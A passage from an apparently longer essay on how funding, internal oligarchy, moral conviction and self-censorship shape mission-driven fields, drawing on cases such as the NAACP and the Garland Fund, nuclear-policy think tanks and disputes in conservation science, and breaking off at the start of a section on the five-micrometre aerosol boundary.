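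Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues (2017), in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, found that foundations making grants to American environmental groups between 1961 and 2000 favoured those that held mainstream views and avoided protest. The foundations also favoured older groups and those on the north-eastern seaboard, which looks more like a preference for the familiar than a plan to make environmentalism less radical. A foundation that cared only about results might also choose an established group with a long record.

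Funders have practical reasons to be cautious. A programme officer has to justify each grant to a board, and six research reports are easier to justify than a campaign of blockades. American tax law has also penalised private foundations since 1969 for spending money on lobbying. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) describes the usual methods of philanthropy as favouring gradual change, technical expertise and persuading elites, and adds that appeals based on research have recently had little effect on American policymakers.

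### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

Some funders go further and change what an existing organisation does. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, calls this *movement capture*. Her case study is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), whose lawyers won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools. She argues that a foundation had steered the NAACP towards schools and away from its earlier priority of stopping lynching and other mob violence against Black people.

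The earlier campaign had made progress. The House of Representatives passed an anti-lynching bill in 1922, though the Senate never passed it. In 1923 the NAACP won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob is not fair.

The foundation was the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund. It began in 1922 with about $1 million that Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate, had at first refused to inherit. Garland told the directors not to use grants to control anyone's policy, and their first grants to the NAACP paid for publicity against lynching. In May 1929, with the money running down, the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to consider only projects that a director or committee sponsored.

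Francis treats this as the turning point. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the Fund's board, had recommended in 1924 that the Fund put the campaign against lynching first. By October 1929 a committee of Johnson, the lawyer Morris Ernst and the editor Lewis Gannett had asked for roughly $300,000 for a broad legal campaign. The campaign against lynching was to get $10,000, the smallest item in the budget. In 1930 the board voted six to five for a plan that offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing and included no programme against racial violence.

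Letters from those months show Walter White of the NAACP trying to find out what Morris Ernst wanted. In January White gave Johnson a list of the NAACP's work that put racial violence at the top and left out education. In March he promised to supply whatever Ernst specified, then sent a draft, adding "I have no pride of authorship". Francis also read the NAACP board's minutes from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often they mentioned each issue. Racial violence was mentioned most often every year until 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply.

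The legal historian John Fabian Witt reads the same events differently. Dan Ernst (2020), in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, reports Witt's argument that the NAACP's leaders turned the Fund's money towards an agenda they already had. Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, notes that the litigation campaign received only about 3 per cent of the Fund's spending. Many of the directors were radicals who distrusted courts, and after the Wall Street crash the promised $100,000 shrank to barely $30,000. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, presents the lawsuits as part of a strategy for building Black power. They would bring tax money into Black communities and give Black workers the education and legal protection they needed to organise.

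Some of Francis's evidence is weaker than it first appears. A board that has just accepted a large grant for school cases will naturally spend its meetings discussing schools, whatever its members would have preferred. Francis also relies on the Fund's long-standing interest in education, but much of what its directors called education was workers' colleges and political publicity, and they used the same word for the advertisements against lynching. The NAACP might also have changed its priorities without any grant, because lynching had become less common. The Tuskegee Institute, which kept the best-known count, recorded 51 Black victims in 1922 and 7 in 1929, though the number rose to 20 in 1930.

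The letters are good evidence that Morris Ernst shaped the final proposal and that White would have written a different one, but they don't show that White or Johnson thought the school cases were a bad idea.

Francis and Witt may disagree less than they seem to, because an organisation can accept a grant gladly and still do less for its main cause. Suppose an organisation spends all of its 100 units of money and staff time on that cause. A funder offers 60 units for a second cause if the organisation adds 40 of its own. The leaders believe that a unit spent on the second cause does 80 per cent as much good. Accepting would then do 140 units of good (60 through the main cause and 80 through the second), compared with 100 if they refuse. They should accept, even though work on their main cause falls by 40 per cent. Something similar may have happened at the NAACP, which kept lobbying for an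 anti-lynching law while, according to Francis, the school cases took up most of its resources.

This doesn't explain why the NAACP stayed with schools for two decades after the Fund's money had nearly run out. Its own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, narrowed the campaign to education in 1934 because $10,000 would not pay for transport cases as well. Later lawyers may have believed in the strategy, or continued it because each victory made the next case easier to win. It is also unclear what the older campaign against lynching could have achieved with the same money, since Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022.

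### Money that followed protest

By the 1960s the civil rights movement was much larger and could seek money from many more donors. In the 1970s the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that paid staff and outside money accounted for much of the activism of the 1960s. If they were right, the money should have arrived before the protests.

Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this in 1986 by comparing newspaper records of protests with data on funding. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, they found that protest came before funding. Funding for civil rights organisations declined after 1973, once the disruption had died down. Jenkins and Halcli, who studied grants between 1953 and 1990, also judged foundation patronage "overwhelmingly reactive" to protest, in a passage quoted in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*.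 There were exceptions. In 1953, two years before the Montgomery bus boycott, the Field Foundation began supporting the NAACP, and two other foundations began funding voter education through the Highlander Center, a training school for activists.

Jenkins and Eckert called the effect of the money *channelling*. Funders mostly chose moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and made the organisations they supported more moderate. But some deliberately supported militant groups, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from the militants' "Black power" agenda. In a 1969 study that Francis cites, however, Robert Allen thought that Ford Foundation grants had moved the Congress of Racial Equality from Black power towards Black capitalism.

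Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate Black organisations received more funding as the movement became more militant between 1950 and 1970, and he concluded that militancy had made donors more generous to moderates. The timing is consistent with his explanation, but the moderates' own successes, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, could also have attracted donors.

Even if funders only react to protest, they help decide which organisations survive when it ends. Volunteers leave, and the organisations that can still pay salaries carry on. An activist who joins five years later may find only those organisations and assume their methods are the movement's.

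These findings are compatible with Francis's account of the NAACP. Francis expects capture mainly where an organisation is young or short of money and has few funders to choose from. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation or large donor had supported the NAACP. The Niskanen Center's *How Philanthropy Diverts Social Movements* reports Erica Kohl-Arenas's similar finding that dependence on foundations limited what the California farmworker movement could do. Having several donors helps only if they want different things. This is a concern in AI safety, where a few funders supply much of the money.

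### Nuclear-weapons analysts and their donors

Funders can also affect what a field's experts are willing to write. Earlier scholars had described widespread self-censorship and conformism among think-tank analysts of nuclear-weapons policy. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) investigated whether donors helped to cause this.

Egeland and Pelopidas surveyed the funding of 45 of the world's top foreign-policy think tanks and conducted interviews. Most of the think tanks were in Europe and the United States, with others in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. Effectively all of them accepted money from companies that work on nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that such funding has "real effects on intellectual freedom".

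The survey can't establish that by itself. If almost every think tank takes the money, there is no unfunded group to compare them with, so the evidence of an effect comes from the interviews. Interviews are a sensible way to study self-censorship, because an analyst who deletes a paragraph before anyone reads it leaves no other trace. But people who feel constrained may be more willing to talk, and an analyst can misjudge what a donor would have tolerated. Responsible Statecraft (2021) acknowledged that its earlier survey did not prove that funding had changed the think tanks' work, partly because few of them disclose who pays for a particular project.

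According to the Morning Star, the study started from the premise that many leading think tanks had been indifferent or hostile to reforms such as the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A think tank could answer that its analysts doubt the treaty because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. It could also say that donors chose it because they liked its existing views. If so, its analysts would not be taking orders, but donors' choices would still shape the field, because analysts with other views would find it harder to get a job.

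Researchers could test some of this by studying the MacArthur Foundation's decision to leave nuclear policy. They could compare what its former grantees published before and after they lost the money with what similar think tanks published over the same years. If the grantees turned to arms companies for replacement funds and then became less critical of nuclear weapons, that would be stronger evidence than interviews. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas call for greater transparency about funding. Pelopidas's research programme refuses money from anyone with a stake in nuclear weapons.

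### The iron law of oligarchy

An organisation can change its goals without pressure from any donor. The classic argument comes from Robert Michels, a German sociologist and disillusioned socialist, in *Political Parties* (1911). Michels studied European socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because they were formally committed to democracy. If even they came under the control of a few leaders, other organisations had little hope of avoiding it. The argument of what Michels called the "iron law of oligarchy" runs roughly as follows:

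1. A large organisation cannot settle everything in mass meetings, so its members must delegate work to officials.
2. Full-time officials gain knowledge and experience that members lack, and they control the funds and the newspaper.
3. Most members have little time for party business and are content to let someone else do it, so they rarely remove officials.
4. Officials come to depend on the organisation for their income and standing. A former factory worker who has become a party secretary does not want to return to the factory.
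5. Officials therefore avoid any action that might destroy the organisation, even if it would serve the original aim.

The first three steps lead to oligarchy, meaning rule by a few, and the last two lead to caution. An organisation can have one without the other, and many of the later disputes about Michels are really about whether oligarchs must be cautious.

In August 1914 the Social Democrats in the German parliament voted to finance the First World War, although their party had long campaigned against such a war. The vote seemed to support the whole argument, and some of the leaders did fear that the government would otherwise suppress the party. But many also believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia, and ordinary supporters shared that belief, so the vote does not clearly show officials betraying their members.

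Michels's claim, taken as a strict law, has a well-known counterexample. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and often replaced each other. The printers had many clubs and friendships of their own, which made it easier to organise against the leadership. They were also well paid and respected, so an official who lost an election had less to fear from going back to printing. These facts undercut Michels's third and fourth steps, and suggest that his argument is sound where its premises hold.

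### Rules that become goals

Leaders in Michels's account know what they stand to lose, but Robert Merton, in his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", explained how goals can shift even when nobody has a selfish motive. A bureaucracy needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for doing so. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, which Merton called the displacement of goals.

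Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken this condition by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American ship with an American expedition. The residence rule was presumably meant to ensure that new citizens had a real connection with the country, and few applicants could have shown a stronger connection than Balchen.

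This kind of displacement leads fairly directly to ossification. Staff who value a rule for its own sake, like psychoanalysts who learned their rules as students, may see no reason to check whether it still works. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary prudence, because a rule that looks foolish in one case may prevent favouritism in many others.

### When the drift does not happen

Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash, in *Social Movement Organizations* (1966), argued that an organisation may drift towards caution, but may also split, disappear or become more radical. They expected Michels's pattern mainly in "becalmed" organisations, which have a secure place in society but are no longer growing, and whose leaders control jobs and other material rewards.

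In their sharpest argument, they use Michels's own premises to dispute his conclusion. If members are apathetic and a few leaders are in charge, those leaders will decide policy. When the leaders are more radical than the members, oligarchy should therefore make the organisation more radical.

Zald and Ash also thought that an organisation could resist pressure to compromise by demanding a lot of its members and keeping some distance from the rest of society. A closed group may keep its original goal for decades, but its isolation may also keep it from learning that its methods are failing. A group with a narrow goal is more likely to close after reaching it than one with a broad goal. Zald and Ash drew these propositions from existing case studies, so the same cases can't also serve as an independent test of them.

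President Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It raised money from millions of small donors and paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which researchers declared effective in 1955. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to about 5,500 in 1957. In 1958 the foundation took up birth defects and arthritis instead of closing.

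David Sills had studied the foundation's volunteers for *The Volunteers*, published the year before that decision. He expected the organisation to find a new purpose because many volunteers valued it for more than its work on polio, and its fundraising methods would work for other diseases. Sociologists call such a change *goal succession*, to distinguish it from displacement.

The foundation's staff probably did want to keep their jobs, but disbanding would also have thrown away a national network of volunteers that had just helped to defeat a disease. The Townsend movement, which campaigned in the 1930s for generous old-age pensions, also outlived its original purpose. After the government's own pension scheme took away much of the movement's appeal, its leaders kept it going partly with social events and sales of vitamin pills, but it never found a new purpose as valuable as the polio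 charity's.

### Paid staff in the pro-choice movement

Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study of 13 American pro-choice organisations examined what happens when professionals replace volunteers. Professional activists generally did not found the organisations. They tended to arrive later and introduce formal membership lists, voting rules and a clear division of work. Some founders resisted because informal arrangements left them in control. Formal rules can therefore reduce one person's power, which complicates the idea that bureaucracy and oligarchy always grow together.

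Staggenborg found that formal organisations with paid staff survived better when conditions were bad. This mattered after 1973, when the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* and many supporters thought they had won. Opponents then organised to reverse the decision, and groups with an office and paid staff could respond. These groups also found it easier to work in coalitions, because they could spare someone to attend the meetings.

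The drawback was a shift towards established tactics such as lobbying. Staff who know how to lobby, and whose wages depend on a steady income, have reasons to prefer it to street protest. But opponents of abortion had taken their campaign to Congress and the state legislatures, so lobbying may also have been the right response. Evidence of what formal organisations did when lobbying stopped working would help to distinguish the two explanations.

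Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), were much more hostile to formal organisation. They argued that poor people win concessions through disruption, and that building organisations diverts energy from it when it would achieve most. *Organizational Issues* reports that, after a long debate in the 1980s, researchers broadly accepted that organisations can tame a movement but found that they sometimes help it win. Piven and Cloward's advice would have been risky for the pro-choice groups, because a movement that has to defend a legal right for decades can't depend on bursts of protest.

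### Unions that reversed the process

American trade unions are a good test of whether an organisation can recover, because by the 1990s many had settled into the pattern Michels predicted. The share of American wage earners who belonged to a union fell from about a third in the mid-1950s to less than 14 per cent in 2000, yet many union officials concentrated on serving existing members and made little effort to recruit new ones.

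Some legal scholars trace this partly to the labour laws of the 1930s, under which a union that wins a majority vote represents every worker in the workplace. A union with that status can survive for years without persuading anyone new. According to Witt, the designers wanted a structure that would preserve the gains of an organising drive after the excitement had passed, and fights with Communists had taught some of them to value central control. If both accounts are right, the rules that protected unions in the 1930s later made it easier for their leaders to do nothing.

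Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman, in *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), compared 14 local unions in northern California. Some had changed substantially and now used confrontational tactics to organise new workers, while others had changed little. Voss and Sherman identified three things that distinguished the locals that changed most. A political crisis, such as a scandal or a lost strike, had brought in new leaders. Some of those leaders had been activists in other movements and saw the unions' decline as a reason to try something different. The national union also supported the change with money and trained staff.

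The last of these might not have surprised Michels. A national union can take over a failing local and replace its officers, so some of the recovery depended on central power rather than members' votes. The iron law includes claims about both democracy and caution, and the California unions are better evidence against the claim about caution.

The study covers a small number of locals in one region, and it relies heavily on interviews with organisers and staff, who had reason to present their arrival as important. It would be more convincing if someone had predicted which locals would change. Still, outsiders played a similar part in the biomedical subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied. People who know another way of working may more easily see that the usual way is optional.

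### Conditions that separate the outcomes

Researchers wrote about most of these organisations because something notable had happened to them, so the cases can't show how often goals shift. But differences between them help explain some of the outcomes.

A funder's influence depends partly on how much the organisation would lose by refusing. A group with six equal donors risks a sixth of its budget if it turns one down, while a group with a single donor may have to close. The terms of the grant matter too. If the NAACP could have run the school cases entirely on the Fund's money, the cases would have been less of a threat to its work against lynching.

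When the pressure comes from inside, much depends on what the leaders would do if they lost their posts. The printers' officials could return to a respected trade, while Michels's party secretaries would have had to go back to factory work. Similarly, a doctor at a modern charity can return to a hospital, but a colleague who has spent a whole career in one small field may have nowhere else to go, and so has more reason to defend the charity's existing programme.

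A visible measure of success, like the conservationists' count of tigers, also makes a shift in goals easier to notice. Everyone could see that polio had declined, so the foundation had to give a public reason for continuing. Union leaders could dispute the causes of their unions' decline but not the membership figures. A think tank that aims to reduce the risk of nuclear war has no comparable number, so its work could move a long way towards its donors' interests without its ever having to announce a change.

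## Shared moral purpose and the cost of dissent

People in mission-driven fields sometimes keep quiet to protect an income, as when an analyst deletes a paragraph to avoid upsetting a donor. They also sometimes keep quiet because they believe that speaking up would hurt someone or damage the cause.

If a conservationist wrongly argues that nature reserves don't work, and governments listen, species could die out, whereas a cosmologist who wrongly doubts dark matter may annoy colleagues but harms nobody outside the profession. Fellow conservationists may therefore see the critic as a danger to the animals, or as someone who doesn't care about them. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, describes how American partisans feel less sympathy for supporters of the other party, even over a sprained ankle, apparently because they see their opponents as immoral. Although colleagues don't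 belong to rival parties, their disputes about methods can come to resemble party politics when each side thinks the other is doing harm.

Conservationists also have opponents, such as logging companies, who can quote ecologists' doubts about each other's data. An ecologist with such doubts may therefore prefer not to publish them. Fear of losing allies can have the same effect, for instance when AI safety researchers hesitate to criticise AI companies.

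Urgency adds to the pressure. Soulé (1985), in *What is Conservation Biology?*, called the new field a "crisis discipline" in which "one must act before knowing all the facts", and compared its relation to ecology with that of surgery to physiology. One example was western New Guinea, where the Indonesian government rushed to create national parks as loggers and settlers moved in. No biologist had visited two of the largest areas recommended. Later visits confirmed that these areas had distinctive wildlife, and development soon ruled out all but minor changes to the park boundaries. Insisting on a survey first might have lost the land. The example justifies acting on weak evidence, but not discouraging people from checking it afterwards.

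### One finding and three responses

Colleagues who dislike a finding can try to refute it, ask an editor not to publish it, or make life harder for the person who produced it. Mark Vellend, a Canadian ecologist, has experienced all three.

In 2013 Vellend sent *Nature* an analysis that combined many earlier plant surveys. It found that the number of species in local patches of habitat had not fallen overall, because newcomers had replaced the native plants that disappeared. The number of species worldwide could still be falling. Suppose ten islands each have ten plant species found nowhere else. If every island loses three and gains the same three weeds, each still has ten species, but the total across the islands falls from 100 to 73.

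According to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Science Police* (2017), one of *Nature*'s reviewers accepted that Vellend had explained this distinction but expected journalists to ignore it and report that biodiversity was not declining. The reviewer thought it important "not to pave the way for that conclusion". *Nature* rejected the paper, but it rejects most papers, so the comment doesn't prove why. Another leading journal published it soon afterwards, and in 2014 *Science* published a similar result from a different team, so the reviewer at most delayed the finding.

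Other ecologists tried to refute it. They pointed out that the surveys came mainly from Europe and North America, left out land converted to farms or cities, and often lacked a historical baseline. Some sites were also recovering from earlier damage, which could hide losses elsewhere. In *Biodiversity gains?*, an editorial in *Biological Conservation*, Primack, Miller-Rushing and colleagues (2018) judged these criticisms sound but still found the analysis reasonable given the available data. Several later studies had found similar patterns. The exchange was useful even to those who disagreed with Vellend, because the critics had described what better data would look like.

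One scientist sent Vellend a series of hostile e-mails. When Vellend asked for a more constructive tone or an end to the messages, the scientist replied in part, "Consider me your personal scientific watchdog". Vellend carried on, but a student who heard the story might choose another topic without anyone ever knowing.

### Protective motives

Vellend's reviewer apparently wanted to protect conservation from a misunderstanding. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, argue that such motives are common. They define scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality. They think scientists often do this themselves to protect their own reputations, a colleague or a vulnerable group, although people usually associate censorship with intolerant officials. For example, a supervisor who warns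 a student away from a dangerous topic may be acting kindly while suppressing an idea.

Some of their evidence comes from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech organisation, which recorded 486 cases between 2000 and June 2023 in which people targeted scholars for their teaching or research. In 64 of these cases, scholars had targeted a peer's work, nearly always citing concerns about harm. But complainants choose which reasons to give, and someone who wants to damage a rival out of envy has good reason to cite concern for vulnerable people instead. The list also leaves out cases that never became public.

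An experiment by Stephen Ceci's team, described by Clark and colleagues, gives better evidence that moral concerns can affect supposedly technical judgements. University ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals to study discrimination against women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them consistently. Like Mahoney's referees, they were stricter when they disliked where the research might lead. No one could have detected this from a single rejection letter. For the same reason, a researcher whose weak paper is rejected can sincerely but wrongly believe that the editors censored it.

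People who each withhold a little evidence to protect a shared cause can together mislead a whole field. Suppose researchers do 100 equally good studies of a claim, and 60 count against it. If authors and reviewers hold back two-thirds of those 60, the journals will contain 40 studies for the claim and 20 against. A newcomer who reads all of them carefully will reach the wrong conclusion, even if everyone who held back a study meant well.

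### What psychology professors keep to themselves

Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, tried to measure how much scholars hold back. They first interviewed 41 scholars to learn which conclusions were hardest to discuss, and chose ten, mostly about sex, race and politics. These included the conclusions that evolution explains psychological differences between men and women, and that gender bias is not the main reason for the shortage of women in science and engineering. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 American universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 (just over 10 per cent) answered at least some questions.

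For each of the ten statements, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. They also rated how reluctant they would be to share their view at a professional event such as a conference, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). The averages ranged from 26 to 50. For nine of the statements, professors who believed them were more reluctant to speak than those who didn't. The exception was the statement that academia discriminates against Black people, where the doubters were more reluctant. Someone listening to conference discussions would therefore underestimate how many professors held the unpopular views.

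The survey also asked what professors feared would happen if they spoke openly on these topics, and which punishments they would support for a scholar who reached the most taboo kind of conclusion, a genetic or evolutionary explanation for why one race or sex does worse than another. The averages, again out of 100, were far apart:

| | Risk professors saw to themselves | Support for doing it to the scholar |
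|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social media | 64 | 11 |
| Ostracism | 55 | 15 |
| Insulting labels | 53 | 10 |
| Dismissal | 18 | 6 |

Support for ordinary scientific criticism averaged 93. Most respondents also looked down on colleagues who petition journals to retract papers on moral grounds.

Professors may overestimate how hostile their colleagues are, but their fear could be reasonable even if their estimate were accurate. If 5 per cent of colleagues would publicly attack a speaker, and 50 colleagues hear the talk, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will do so. Students and strangers can join in.

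Professors with and without tenure reported the same reluctance, averaging 40 points in both groups. This suggests that the longer contracts discussed earlier would free researchers to try risky projects but would not make them much more outspoken on moral questions. Tenure protects a professor's salary, but the respondents worried more about insults and ostracism.

These figures have serious limitations. Nine out of ten invited professors did not answer. Those who did resembled the rest in rank, age, sex and politics, but people who felt silenced may have been keener to take part, which would exaggerate self-censorship, or the most frightened may have stayed away, which would hide some of it. The survey also measured how reluctant professors said they would feel to speak, and some would probably speak anyway.

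Professors may also be reluctant for innocent reasons, as when an expert on memory avoids discussing crime rates out of tact or ignorance. It would help to know how reluctant the same professors are to raise awkward but morally neutral subjects, such as a senior colleague's failed experiment. Psychology as a whole is an academic discipline rather than a mission-driven field, so the survey can't show how strong these pressures are in a field like conservation.

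### The quarrel over conservation

Soulé's 1985 article set out the values of conservation biology, then a new field, alongside its scientific assumptions. One value was that "diversity of organisms is good", which Soulé said nobody could test or prove. Stating the values openly helped readers distinguish them from claims that evidence could overturn, such as the claim that species survive better in larger reserves. But if a value helps to define a field, colleagues may ask whether someone who questions it belongs there.

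*The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) recounts how Peter Kareiva testified in the early 1990s for environmentalists who wanted to limit logging to protect the spotted owl. Loggers sat at the back of the courtroom with their children, holding signs that read "You care more about owls than my children". Kareiva helped win protection for the owl but remained troubled by the signs.

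By 2012 Kareiva was chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, the largest and richest environmental organisation in the world. In *What Is Conservation Science?*, Kareiva and Marvier (2012) proposed new principles to replace Soulé's, saying that conservationists should try to improve human lives as well as protect biodiversity, and should work with companies. Critics answered that the founders had never ignored people, and Soulé's article had indeed said that planners of national parks should consider indigenous peoples and the local economy. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much weight to give human interests, and whether companies were useful partners or the cause of the problem.

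Soulé replied in 2013 that the new approach was "a radical departure from conservation" and would hasten ecological collapse. Evidence could bear on the prediction of collapse, but calling the approach a departure from conservation is more a judgement about who belongs in the field.

The same year, Soulé, the biologist E. O. Wilson and others wrote to The Nature Conservancy's president that Kareiva's views were "wrongheaded, counterproductive, and ethically dubious". A letter to someone's employer can threaten that person's job, whatever the writers intended, although a charity's president should probably hear that eminent biologists think its strategy is mistaken. In a journal article, the ecologist Stuart Pimm compared Kareiva to a prostitute working for industry. Kareiva was still chief scientist in late 2014, but a junior researcher with the same opinions would have had much less protection.

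Kareiva also complained that reviewers accepted bad news about nature without criticism, while any paper with good news "gets hammered". Kareiva had edited journals for thirty years and was well placed to notice this, but was also one of the main parties to the dispute. Researchers could test the claim with Mahoney's method, by sending reviewers the same bird survey with either falling or rising numbers.

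In November 2014 Tallis and Lubchenco published *Working together*, which had 238 co-signatories and called for an end to "vitriolic, personal battles". They wanted conservationists to accept every reason for protecting nature, whether ethical or practical, and to hear from more women and more cultures. Heather Tallis was lead scientist at The Nature Conservancy, so she was not a neutral party. They also warned that the quarrel was "inhibiting funding", a version of the fear that public disagreement damages the cause. But they wanted more people to take part and better evidence about which conservation methods work, and did not ask anyone to keep quiet.

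Simon Pooley, a reader of the article, asked how an ethic could be both unified and diverse. The problem is practical, because a charity that accepts every reason for protecting nature must still decide whether to spend its money on a remote reserve or on a farming project that helps birds and villagers.

The dispute was unpleasant, but it doesn't show that conservation had ossified. Kareiva and Marvier published their challenge in a prominent journal, and Kareiva's employer put some of their ideas into practice, for instance by working with Dow Chemical on restoration projects.

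### How divided conservationists were

A newcomer who followed the quarrel might have thought that every conservationist had to choose a side. Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided*, surveyed 9,264 conservationists from 149 countries and found otherwise. Respondents said how far they agreed with 38 statements about the aims and methods of conservation. Statistical analysis grouped many of the answers into three themes:

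| | Share of respondents opposed |
|---|---|
| Giving people a central role in conservation | 5.4% |
| Protecting species and ecosystems for their own sake, guided by science | 2.3% |
| Using markets and working with corporations | 28.1% |

Sandbrook and colleagues found a single broad cluster of respondents, and the great majority supported both the science-led approach and the focus on people and markets, which writers often treated as opposites. If the public dispute had reflected opinion in the field, respondents should have formed two groups, with Kareiva's supporters favouring people and markets over the science-led approach and traditionalists doing the reverse.

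The survey probably makes agreement look easier than it is, because it did not ask people to choose between conflicting aims. Someone can support both wildlife and villagers until a proposed reserve would force a village to move. One of the most divisive questions was whether it is acceptable to displace people for protected areas. Sandbrook and colleagues also circulated the survey online, and the sample overrepresented highly educated people from wealthy and English-speaking countries. The survey appeared several years after the worst of the quarrel, so some people may have changed their minds by then.

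Even so, the leading figures in the dispute were mostly senior North Americans, and their views were not typical. Respondents from Africa, Asia and Latin America supported people-centred conservation more than those from North America and Europe did. Senior conservationists favoured markets and corporate partnerships more than junior ones did. The promotion model would predict this gap if leaders who liked these methods chose like-minded successors. But people may also come to favour working with companies once raising money becomes their job.

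### When restraint is justified

The best argument for restraint begins with the fact that some claims do more harm than others if they are wrong. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, B the benefit of publishing it if it is true, and H the harm if it is false. Publication does more good than harm, on average, when

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

If B and H are equal, the claim only needs to be more likely true than false. If H is nine times as large as B, the claim needs to be more than 90 per cent likely. A conservation journal could therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence that a hunting ban is unnecessary than that a rare beetle has an extra spot. The editors would have to apply the same standard to claims they welcome. Cancer surgeons called randomised trials "Russian roulette" with patients' lives but did not apply the same caution to their own belief in radical mastectomy, which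 was the more harmful mistake.

Vellend's reviewer made a different argument, which was that even a true finding would do harm because the public would misunderstand it. Let M be the harm from misuse, which occurs whether or not the claim is true. Publication is then worthwhile only if

p × B − (1 − p) × H − M > 0.

If M is larger than B, the claim should stay unpublished even when p is 1, so an author can't answer this objection by collecting more data, as they could a demand for stronger evidence. A field that regularly accepted this objection would stop learning from unwelcome results, which is ossification as defined earlier.

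Everything then depends on the size of M, which people rarely check. The public confusion that the reviewer predicted did not follow the publication of Vellend's paper, although the paper might have attracted more attention in *Nature*. The fear had some basis. In 2017 the biologist R. Alexander Pyron argued in the *Washington Post* that human-caused extinction is not a problem, partly because non-native reptiles could replace the native ones of South Florida. Primack and colleagues cite this as an example of the debate reaching the public, but still conclude that journals should publish sound findings whether the news is good or bad. Rejecting Vellend's paper would probably not have stopped Pyron, because his argument relies only on the familiar fact that Florida has many non-native reptiles.

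Climate scientists had stronger reasons to worry, because politicians and industry-funded groups were attacking their field. In 2009 someone stole and published thousands of their e-mails. In one exchange, several scientists discussed how to keep papers they disagreed with out of a major international report. The Associated Press found nothing in the e-mails that undermined the basic science of human-caused warming, but opponents used them against the field. Discussing how to exclude the papers probably damaged the field more than the papers would have.

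It can also be hard to tell restraint from ordinary quality control. In 2014 Roger Pielke Jr., who studied climate policy, wrote for the website FiveThirtyEight that there was little evidence that climate change had made weather disasters more common. A think tank campaigned against him, and he left the site within months and later moved into research on sports governance. Pielke says that an official at the National Science Foundation advised him not to apply for a grant because no reviewer would give his proposal a positive score.

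In *Are Cops on the Science Beat?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), Jonathan Gilligan of Vanderbilt University replies that many critics had scientific objections to the article, and that an editor who sincerely thinks a piece is badly flawed should not print it. That is a fair defence of the editor, but it doesn't justify trying to drive someone out of a field. Gilligan adds that a few alarming stories can't show how common such treatment is. Stephan Lewandowsky, James Risbey and Naomi Oreskes also disputed the magazine's account of climate research, saying it had accused them of discouraging research they had encouraged.

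Restraint in publishing is easiest to defend when the work would give someone a dangerous new ability. Clark, Jussim and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to consider harm before publishing work that could increase the risk of a pandemic or nuclear war. Instructions for making a virus more contagious are dangerous because they work, and a rebuttal cannot make them safe. Opponents can quote a finding about local plant diversity, but ecologists can respond to them.

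Gilligan also summarises the philosopher Philip Kitcher's view that scientists should avoid some research if political misuse of the results would probably do more harm than good. Kitcher thought censorship would be worse still, and left the decision to each researcher's conscience. But a field's published record can become biased even without censors. If most researchers in the field have the same fears, they will hold back the same kinds of results, and journals could publish 40 studies for a claim and 20 against when the true balance was 40 for and 60 against.

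## Assumptions built into standards and technology

A belief can be hard to change even in a field whose members speak freely and whose journals publish every sound result, because standards and technology have come to depend on it. Typically, someone makes a provisional claim, and a committee that needs a figure for a guideline adopts it. Teachers pass the figure on without the evidence behind it, and manufacturers, hospitals and regulators design equipment, buildings and rules around it. If a critic then refutes the original claim, people must still rewrite the guideline, retrain staff and replace the equipment. Economists call this *lock-in*, meaning that an early choice persists because later investments depend on it.

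In infection control, for example, specialists for decades divided exhaled particles into two kinds, with a boundary at five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). They thought that larger particles, called droplets, fell to the ground within a metre or two, while smaller ones, called aerosols, could float across a room. The boundary should have been about 100 micrometres.

### Where the five-micrometre boundary came from

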